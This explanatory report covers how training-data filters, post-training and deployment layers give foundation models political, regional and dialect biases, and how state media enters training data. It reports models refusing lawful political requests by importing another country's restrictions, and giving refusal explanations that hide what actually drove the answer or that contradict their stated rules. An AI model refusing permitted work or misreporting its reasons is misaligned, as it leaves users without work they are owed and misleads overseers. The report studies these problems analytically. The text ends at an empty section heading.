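# Bias from Training Data and Filters in Foundation Models, and How Organisations Can Choose a Model That Fits Their Law and Language

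## How a model acquires its values, and what it means for one to fit

A foundation model is a large artificial-intelligence model that a developer trains on broad data and other organisations use as the base for many products. The same model may run a bank's customer-service assistant and a ministry's drafting tool. Most foundation models are large language models (LLMs), which produce text. How the developer made a model heavily affects what it will help with, what it declines and which country's law its answers reflect. An organisation that buys or downloads a model also gets these tendencies, usually without a list of them.

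The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook, asked ten models for a flyer criticising a head of government, for use at a protest. It varied the country and the target, and reported the results in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). A refusal is an answer that declines the request, either openly or by deflecting to something else, and the Board also counted flyers that praised their target as refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) separates open refusals and error messages from answers that leave out or play down key facts. A flyer that omitted the target's worst scandal would belong in the second group, and a count of refusals would miss it.

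### The layers between the request and the flyer

Developers first collect text, most of it from the web. The people who wrote it often don't know that a developer has used it, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build these systems. Some leaders attract far more hostile writing than others, so the raw material for the flyer is uneven before any developer makes a decision about politics.

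A training-data filter is a rule or classifier that selects which documents enter the training collection. Developers define what counts as good text, and Ziems and colleagues cite quality filters as an example of how developers' values can enter a model. If a filter rated pamphlets as low quality, the model would have fewer pamphlets to learn from.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The resulting model has no single opinion. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 opening phrases to a pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The opening words seem to have determined the politics of what followed. The model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think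 tank, in the Foundation's own voice, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". Its completions described Medicare for All as a disaster and abortion access as a right.

Few people use a model in that state. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples, ratings and rules, which shape how it answers and what it refuses. Usually the model first learns to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then learns from comparisons or scores which answers people prefer (preference optimisation). If the samples include polite refusals to write political attack material, the model may learn to refuse to write the flyer.

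Two more layers operate only while the model is in use. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or the buyer places before the user's message. A buyer could use one to forbid campaign material, or to order the model to follow the user exactly. A deployment filter is a separate classifier or rule that blocks or changes requests or answers. It can stop the request before it reaches the model, or overwrite a flyer after half of it has appeared on the screen.

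How much of a model a buyer can see and change depends partly on what the developer has released. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data may stay secret. With a fully open model, outsiders can also inspect the training code and data.

| Layer | Who controls it | Can a buyer see it? | Can a buyer change it? | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
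| Collected text | Its writers, then the developer who gathers it | Only in a fully open model | No | Its effects do |
| Training-data filter | The developer | Only if the developer publishes it | No | Its effects do |
| Pretraining | The developer | The resulting weights, if open | Not without training a new model | Yes |
| Post-training | The developer, then anyone who retrains the weights | In part; the data often stay private | By further training, if the weights are open or the provider offers it | Yes |
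| System prompt | The provider, the buyer or both | The buyer's own, yes; the provider's, not always | The buyer's own | No |
| Deployment filter | The provider or cloud host; a buyer may add one | Often only through its effects | Sometimes | No |

### How post-training moves opinions

Much of the older research on bias traces it to the text collected for pretraining. Recent experiments point more to post-training, and they are specific enough to show how the bias arises.

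*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested several small models at intervals during post-training with 550 value-laden questions. It compared two popular general-purpose datasets for teaching models to follow instructions: WildChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and the stance was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral stance but raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.15. *Value Drifts* suggests that WildChat may have passed on the noncommittal manner of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model whose answers it contains. Later preference optimisation changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets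 expressed nearly the same values. The model's values shifted again when the researchers trained it on a dataset they had built so that those answers expressed different values.

A lean in the training examples can also come out larger than it went in. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They then counted how many of the trained model's answers matched each group's majority, n₁ and n₂, and computed

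Agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

If 70% of the training examples favoured one side, a model that merely mirrored them would score 0.7. On questions covered in training, all five training routes produced a larger majority in the answers than in the examples. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and their training sets contained only opinions, unlike any commercial developer's. The effect probably runs in the same direction in larger products, but its size may differ.

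*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes the boldest claim for post-training. It uses a paired test, which changes one thing, such as the language or the country named, and compares the answers. Bladon and Bent tested models from seven developers that had released both a pretrained and a post-trained version of the same model. They gave each version short stories of conflict between two countries, with the names in both orders, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. A model with a real preference should name a different country for each question, so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually changed.

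Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to even on China after pretraining and favoured it at odds of roughly 18 to 1 after post-training. In six of the seven pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, the shift went in the direction expected from the developer's home country, away from China for the three Western developers and towards it for three of the four Chinese ones. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, although a test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The paper also acknowledges that a pretrained model may hold biases that a forced choice fails to bring out.

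Tam's work gives some reason to take that concession seriously. After post-training, Llama answered the political prompts with balanced lists of arguments, and its scores along an internal axis that separates Republican from Democratic text spanned less than a quarter of their former range. The axis remained, and steering the model along it could still produce partisan text. Tam located the axis in the post-trained version, so the earlier version's scores are hard to read as left or right. The two studies are compatible. Pretraining gives a model a range of positions, and post-training determines which becomes its default, meaning what it does or assumes when neither the user nor the buyer has specified otherwise.

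### What sits in the weights and what sits in the service

Post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and pretraining has already given the model a slant. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore counts it as a common mistake to see post-training as a removable cover over a neutral machine. System prompts and deployment filters are part of the service, outside the weights, and can be replaced without any training.

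DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has restrictions both in the model itself and in the service that runs it. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on some political subjects. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the downloaded model also refuses such questions when it runs on a private machine, without the company's servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, reached through a cloud service, returned error codes to sensitive prompts, and infers that a filter in the service caught the prompts before the model did. This inference is reasonable, but the error codes don't prove it.

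Lin notes that outsiders cannot tell which of a closed model's behaviours come from its weights and which from its filters. The Oversight Board came as close as an outsider can to testing the weights alone by switching off the cloud hosts' optional filters and giving every model the same system prompt. A buyer should instead test the whole configuration that its staff or customers will use, because a result from the developer's app may not hold for the programming interface, and a result from either may not hold for a downloaded copy.

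A buyer who downloads a model can train it further, but how well that works depends on the method. Liu and colleagues started from eleven versions of a model whose answers ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought all eleven to an even split. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, left the versions near where they had started when the set was balanced. The extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. Some approaches that used reinforcement learning never reached one. Smaller models trained on the first model's output also picked up its preferences, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions, so a small model built from a larger one needs its own test.

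### Bias, error, judgement and law

Bias here means a systematic difference in outputs between groups, places, languages or viewpoints. One odd answer is not enough to show bias, because a model's answers are partly random. The same prompt may produce a flyer one time and a refusal the next, so it takes repeated runs to show a pattern. People also use the word for several other things, each of which needs a different remedy.

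A statistical skew shows up when many answers are counted, even if no single answer looks wrong. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it picked the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time.

A factual error is wrong even if it isn't part of a pattern. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a chatbot gave a customer false information and a tribunal held the airline liable. Errors are also a form of bias when they affect one group more than others, such as speakers of a particular language.

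Value judgements can't be checked against a correct answer. Bhatia and colleagues contrast the factual question of what the current immigration rate is with the value question of whether to "close the gates". A buyer can correct a wrong rate, but can only decide how it wants the model to respond to the second question.

A legal requirement binds some people in some places. Thailand punishes insults to its king, so a publisher there has to consider that law when printing a flyer, while a publisher in Australia does not.

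### Why no model is neutral in every sense

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts the political philosopher John Rawls's argument that procedure, aim and effect cannot all be neutral at once, and that neutrality of effect cannot be achieved. In the flyer example, suppose a developer makes its model refuse every flyer against any head of government. The procedure is the same for everyone, and the developer may not intend to help anyone. The effect still favours whoever is in office, because protesters rely on flyers, while heads of government have press departments to make their case.

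Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the political centre is itself a position, and that taking no side tends to help the stronger side. They propose ways to approximate neutrality, each with drawbacks. Refusing to answer is clear and safe but may keep people from learning their rights. Offering a related fact instead of an answer can look like an endorsement, for example when someone asks what a school budget should be and the model gives the current figure. Setting out every reasonable view makes answers long and can make weak views seem more credible than they are.

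A buyer would not want identical answers everywhere either. The notice a landlord must give depends on where the flat is, so a model that gave the same figure for Zurich and Singapore would not be useful. A buyer wants answers that follow the user's own law and don't apply one country's restrictions to people who live under another's. The Oversight Board notes that social-media companies have sometimes handled restrictive laws this way, by blocking a post only in the country whose law forbids it.

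### Why a refusal's stated reason proves little

When a model declines the flyer, it often gives a reason. That reason is also generated text, even if it sounds like inside knowledge. In Matton and colleagues' nursing test, the explanations cited age, traits and skills but never mentioned gender, which the swap had shown to matter. They also found explanations that hid the influence of the model's safety measures, which a buyer would want to know about.

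In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then sent them such requests in fresh conversations. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B stated an absolute ban in 36 categories, but its behaviour matched those bans in about 21% of test items on average. OpenAI's o4-mini followed its stated rules far better, at 80% overall, but gave no testable rule for 13 categories.

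Models differ in the reasons they give for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical grounds for 92% of its refusals, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason for 92% of its refusals. A buyer who sorted refusals by stated reason would therefore mostly be sorting them by each model's usual way of refusing. A refusal that cites Thai law is good evidence that the model has learned something about that law, but poor evidence that anyone instructed it to enforce the law. Paired tests can establish what changes the answer, but tracing the change to a particular layer requires access to the layers.

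### Three kinds of fit

Fit is how well a model meets the legal, linguistic and practical requirements of one buyer's use. It depends on the buyer as well as the model, so a model that fits one buyer may not fit another.

A model fits a jurisdiction if its answers respect the law that governs the buyer and its users, without importing restrictions from elsewhere. It fits a language if it works properly in the languages people will write in. This requires more than fluency, because a model's opinions can change with the language. When Bladon and Bent switched from English to French, Mistral 7B, a French model, went from disfavouring France to favouring it. The size of that shift is uncertain, because in English the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. A model fits a purpose if it does the whole job, including the awkward parts.

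Suppose a campaign group in Brisbane buys a model to write political leaflets in English. The model writes good leaflets on bus fares, so it fits the group's language. Then a member asks for a flyer against the king of Thailand, which is lawful to print in Australia, and the model refuses, citing Thai law. It doesn't fit the group's jurisdiction, and it doesn't fit the group's purpose either, because the group bought it to write political leaflets. An accountancy firm in the same city could use the same model for client letters without any problem.

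## Filters that decide which web text a model learns from

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Much of the archive is menus, privacy notices, computer code, spam and pornography, so developers filter it before training. It is too large for them to read themselves. FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections that researchers built from Common Crawl, together hold 30.9 billion documents even after a first round of cleaning. Developers therefore need a definition of good text that a fast program can apply billions of times, and the shortcuts this requires favour some writers over others.

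### How the filters work

Developers usually start by identifying the language. A small classifier uses the words and letter patterns in a document to estimate the probability of each language, and the developer keeps documents above a threshold, say 0.8 for English. The classifier is trained on samples of each language and gives its highest probabilities to text that resembles them. A page in a dialect, or one that mixes English with Tagalog, can miss the threshold for every language and be left out.

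A word blocklist is a cruder filter. In the best-known example, Google built C4, the training collection for its T5 model, from Common Crawl and dropped any page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms, whatever the context. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran that list and a list of hate terms over samples of Common Crawl. The hate list's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it could flag harmless text such as a wedding notice.

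Perplexity filters compare each page with a reference text. The developer trains a small language model on text it trusts, often Wikipedia, and measures how well that model predicts the page. For a page of N words,

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to word i after seeing the words before it. If every word on a page had a probability of 1/50, the page's perplexity would be 50. A low figure means that the page reads like the reference text, and the developer discards pages above a cut-off. A string of search keywords gets a high perplexity, but a good poem may get one too. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, name CCNet, a pipeline from 2019, as an early user of this method.

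Newer filters are classifiers that learn from examples what counts as quality. To make FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, researchers had Meta's Llama 3 rate sample pages for educational value and trained a small classifier to predict its ratings. DCLM, another English collection, uses a classifier that distinguishes ordinary web pages from text that resembles instructions and answers. In both cases, someone has to choose the examples or write the instructions for rating them.

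### GPT-3's rule

OpenAI's GPT-3 is old now, but its developers published their filter in enough detail to work through the arithmetic. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a classifier to tell trusted text from a random sample of Common Crawl. The trusted text was Wikipedia, books and web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. The classifier gave each document a score s between 0 and 1. For each document the developers then drew a random number X from a Pareto distribution with shape 9, and kept the document if

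X > 1 − s.

This version of the distribution starts at zero, and most draws from it are small. The chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − s in place of x gives

P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹.

| Score s | Chance of keeping the document |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.84% |
| 0.0 | 0.20% |

The random draw let a few low-scoring documents through so that the collection would contain some text unlike the reference. But a document's chance of being kept rises steeply with its score. Near a score of 0.5, an increase of 0.01 raises that chance by about 6%, so a modest bias in the classifier's scores becomes a larger bias in the collection.

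### Which school newspapers scored high

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from its published description and applied it to writing whose origins they could trace. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high-school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. The articles all belong to the same genre, and census and school statistics describe the places where the students live.

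Average scores were higher for schools in areas with expensive houses (a correlation of 0.27) and many graduates (0.30). They were lower in rural counties (−0.30) and in counties that voted Republican in 2016 (−0.33). Because wealth, education and urban location are correlated, Gururangan and colleagues ran a regression on 968 schools to separate their effects. Higher home values, a larger share of adults with degrees, an urban location, a larger school and being a public school each raised the score with the others held constant. The effects were small. A one-point increase out of 100 required a doubling of home values, a quadrupling of school size or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

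GPT-3's rule would enlarge these differences. In the regression, moving from a wholly urban county to a wholly rural one lowers the expected score by about 0.07. For an article that would otherwise score 0.30, that drop cuts the chance of selection from 0.84% to 0.59%, so the collection would hold about 30% fewer articles of this kind.

Subject and style affected scores more than place did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added nine points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five.

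These preferences are harder to defend because the score does not seem to track other kinds of merit. Gururangan and colleagues compared 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy with 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.085). A filter like this offers little protection against state-controlled news, which also reads like news. In 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12). The essay question affected the scores far more. Answers about misleading advertisements scored well, while answers about travelling in groups, which tend to bring out personal experiences, scored badly. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, a leading American award, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and even lower than a collection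 of self-published fiction.

The schools are not a random sample, since they all used the same website template, and the poorest schools may have no online newspaper. The rebuilt classifier may also differ somewhat from OpenAI's. Still, the study shows how a filter can favour wealthier places without any rule about wealth. The filter's developers chose professional and encyclopaedic writing as their examples, and students in wealthier places write more like those examples.

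### Dialect

Many Black Americans use African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to look for this variety in 12 open pretraining collections. The share of documents in which the classifier found it ranged from 0.007% in the first version of the RedPajama collection to 0.18% in the second, which has had much less filtering. In FineWeb-Edu, included as an extreme case, the share was 0.0009%, roughly a thirtieth of that in FineWeb.

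C4 allows a more direct comparison because it exists both with and without its blocklist. According to Deas and colleagues' counts, the list cut the whole collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, and cut documents classified as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. The list also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", the most common feature in the unfiltered text, became much rarer after filtering.

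The blocklist also partly worked as intended. Three native speakers judged samples from the filtered and unfiltered versions, and found fewer of the filtered texts inappropriate for a model to produce or likely to reinforce stereotypes. They still judged 28.9% of the filtered texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Both figures are uncertain because the three rarely agreed on these judgements.

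Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. They took equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans, from the second RedPajama collection. After putting the filters' scores on a common scale, they found that 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language.

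This result is less certain than it looks because the classifier that picked the documents makes many mistakes. When the native speakers checked its choices in C4, they found features of the dialect in only 31% of documents it had given a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The test of 16 filters used documents above 0.8, so some of the low scores may have correctly gone to spam. The documents in African American Language were also about a third shorter on average, which could lower their scores in a filter that favours longer documents. The same classifier produced the C4 counts, so the 37% is also uncertain.

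A second test used real conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Most of the filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. But few transcripts of ordinary conversation are available online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than the filters do.

### Filters against harmful text

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured which people lose mentions when developers try to filter out harmful text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and found mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They grouped these people by gender and by Western or postcolonial origin, and ran seven filters on the text around each name.

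| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
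| Quality, modelled on pages recommended on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

*Share of mentions that each filter removed, from Stranisci and Hardmeier.*

Most of the harm filters removed women at a higher rate than men, although Perspective removed both at nearly the same rate. Part of the gap comes from removing pornography, which most developers want to do. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor. The quality filters removed much more text than the harm filters, and they removed men at a higher rate than women.

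The quality filters were also poor at removing harmful text. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the other filters flagged as harmful. A developer can't rely on a quality filter to remove toxic text. Toxicity filters also differ in what they flag. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any strategy for removing harmful text from the pretraining data.

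In a June 2026 follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues examined whether the same kinds of text are removed both before training and when the model is in use. They ran four training-data filters and three guardrails (classifiers that filter text during deployment) over sentences from Common Crawl. At least one training filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences, and none flagged another 257,210.

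Among the flagged sentences, Meta's Llama Guard 3 marked 38% of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. It marked 30% of those mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and C4's word list showed the same pattern at higher rates. The list of hate terms flagged transgender mentions slightly less often, because it contains no vocabulary about transgender people.

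Every sentence in the comparison had already set off at least one filter, so these percentages don't show how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 96% of mentions of Central Americans, against 26% for other regions. But C4's list of sexual words caught 99% of the Central American mentions, while a general toxicity classifier caught only 8%, so the result could come from a batch of similar pornographic pages in the sample.

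Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the training filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so needless removals are probably less common in practice. Among the errors, one toxicity classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart, and all four training filters passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

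The guardrails also differed in what they classified as harmful. In the text that no training filter had flagged, intellectual property and privacy accounted for 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts, while political sensitivity accounted for 23% of Qwen3Guard's. A buyer who adds a guardrail to a model also adopts the guardrail developer's choices about what counts as harm.

### How unevenly the regions appear

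*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, September 2026) provides region labels for documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. It infers each document's region from clues in its web address, such as a ".de" ending or "/jp/" in the path. The number of documents differed more than a hundredfold across world regions. Oceania had 719 million labelled English documents, while Central Asia had 4.7 million, plus 15.7 million in its own main languages. Only 546 documents in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, were labelled as Malawian.

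A large collection of web text can also lack variety. Al Ghussin and colleagues looked at 5,954 combinations of language and region, such as Arabic from Egypt, and in 34% of them more than half of the documents came from a single website. A model trained on those documents would learn about the region largely from one site.

The region labels are rough. Only 25.61% of documents received one, and the largest group was British English, with 1.33 billion documents. American English probably ranked lower because so many American sites use ".com", which doesn't identify a country. Where a page declared its own region, even the most confident labels matched it only 41% of the time.

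The counts also don't show that filters caused the gaps, because Al Ghussin and colleagues did not compare the collections with the unfiltered web. People in some regions publish less online, or publish on platforms that Common Crawl doesn't reach, which could also explain the gaps. The shortage matters to a buyer in Malawi whatever its cause, but a developer who wants to fix it needs to know the cause to decide whether to loosen a filter or look for new sources.

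### The case for filtering

Developers filter web text because it improves the models trained on it. Turki and colleagues trained small models with one billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb-2. A Chinese model trained on randomly chosen documents averaged 40.2% on a set of tests, while one trained on documents chosen by a multilingual quality classifier averaged 42.4%. The Spanish figures were 36.4% and 38.6%. Filtering can also greatly reduce the computing that training requires. Turki and colleagues report that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed only a tenth as much text to match one trained on 350 billion tokens of less selective English data.

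Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the classifier's examples of good text included material from MMLU and INCLUDE, two collections of exam questions, and Turki and colleagues tested the models on versions of both. Text that resembles exam questions should help a model pass exams. But scores also rose on tests that don't appear among the classifier's listed examples. On XNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the Chinese model's score went from 35.5% to 41.9%.

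Developers who extend the method from English to other languages might carry over English ideas of quality. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues tested this in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026). They translated about five million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text's embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning across languages. The finished classifier can score a Basque page without translating it. For each language, they kept the top 10% of documents.

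To look for regional bias, they compared models trained on this selection with models trained on text chosen by a classifier that had learned from examples in many languages. The two groups scored about the same. On INCLUDE's regional exam questions, small models in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese averaged 36.0% with the adapted classifier and 35.3% with the other. On CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of different countries' customs, larger models scored 61.6% and 61.4%.

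Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the adaptation adds no regional or cultural bias if the English classifier and the embeddings have none. They did not test that condition, and there is reason to doubt it, because the bias test used the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, the collection in which Deas and colleagues found almost no African American Language. Both sides of the comparison had also been quality-filtered, so it can't show how quality filtering itself affects regional knowledge. The result is still useful for a developer with few good examples in a language such as Basque, since borrowing an English classifier seems to do no worse than the best available alternative.

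### How far the skew reaches the answers

The studies of school newspapers, dialect, gender and region all measure what goes into a collection, but none involved training a model on the result. Gururangan and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was prone to stereotypes and misinformation, as one would expect if its filter couldn't tell reliable news from unreliable news. Other parts of its training could also have caused this behaviour, so it is only suggestive evidence of the filter's effect.

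The experiments that support filtering give better evidence of cause and effect. Turki and colleagues changed how they selected the text while keeping the model size and amount of training the same, and the test scores changed. Filters can therefore affect what a model is able to do, and they can also affect its behaviour. Stranisci and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which removing toxic text before training reduced unsafe output but also lowered benchmark scores.

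The evidence on cultural knowledge is thinner. When Sabolčec and colleagues trained their classifier on English documents alone, the resulting model scored 59.3% on CulturalBench, about two points lower than with the multilingual version. The change in filter is the likely cause, but this is one comparison on one test, and the same English-only classifier made little difference on INCLUDE. None of these studies directly measured whether a filter that removes rural newspapers makes a model worse at serving rural users. To measure this, researchers would have to train two models on the same crawl, one with the filter and one without, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers to rural users' questions.

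Post-training can shift a model's opinions, but it probably can't fill gaps in knowledge as easily. A few thousand examples can teach a model to give balanced answers about Malawi's politics, but they can't replace the local newspapers, court rulings and everyday writing missing from its pretraining data.

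## State-controlled news in training data

Many governments publish large amounts of news that is free to read, and some also decide what other newspapers print. Web crawls collect this text, and quality filters are unlikely to remove it. A government could therefore affect a model's answers even if it has no power over the model's developer.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this idea in six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They needed several studies because they couldn't test it directly: OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, and retraining a large commercial model without state news would cost too much. Instead, the researchers looked for state news in an open collection, checked whether commercial models had been trained on it, trained a small model on it, and then tested whether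 commercial models' answers differed as the small model's behaviour would predict.

### Scripted articles in the web crawl

China's Publicity Department, part of the ruling Communist Party, sends newspapers scripted articles to print. Earlier research had identified 530,694 newspaper articles that probably came from such scripts. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call the combined set "state-coordinated media".

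They compared these articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection built from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of texts from 0 to 1 by the overlap in five-word sequences, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The same method matched only 0.13% of the collection to Chinese Wikipedia. The matches were concentrated in political text. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

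Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who blocked every official Chinese site would therefore still collect most of this text. Most matches shared passages with the state-coordinated articles rather than reprinting them whole, so the 1.64% is better read as a measure of how far official wording has spread.

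State media can take up a larger share of the web in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, puts the share at up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China.

### Official phrases that commercial models can complete

CulturaX is open, but commercial developers may use different collections. To find out whether their models had been trained on state-coordinated text, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such text and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one meant changing less than 40% of the characters.

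The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, the rate for state phrases fell by about half.

Official Chinese is full of set expressions, so a model might guess an ending that it had never seen. To check this, the researchers calculated the entropy of each opening,

H = −Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ),

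where p(xᵢ) is the share of the opening's appearances in a sample of CulturaX that continue with ending xᵢ. An opening with only one ending has an entropy of zero and is easy to complete. This was true of 44% of the web phrases but only 6.5% of the state phrases. The state phrases were harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often, which suggests that they had seen them many times in training.

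The researchers chose phrases that state media repeat often, so these rates don't mean the models had memorised 3% to 10% of all state news. Completing a slogan also doesn't show that the slogan affects what a model writes about politics.

### Training a model on scripted news

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested cause and effect. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 additional documents. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. They trained the third on Chinese web pages that had little or no overlap with state-coordinated text. Every copy then went through the same post-training on 6,706 examples, mostly in English.

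The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with that of a Llama model that had received only the post-training, and to pick the one more favourable to China. If retraining had changed nothing, the copy's answers would be picked about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were picked nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model retrained on all 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

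All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. Some of the shift therefore comes from Chinese text in general, which people write on a censored internet. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence that the scripts themselves matter, because both were Chinese news on similar subjects.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese. It was weaker in English.

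The effect is probably smaller in commercial models than in this experiment. Llama was trained on the Chinese documents last, and later text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and commercial developers may well include Chinese examples in theirs. Repeating the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. State news can change a model's answers, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it has changed those of Claude or GPT.

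### The same question in Chinese and English

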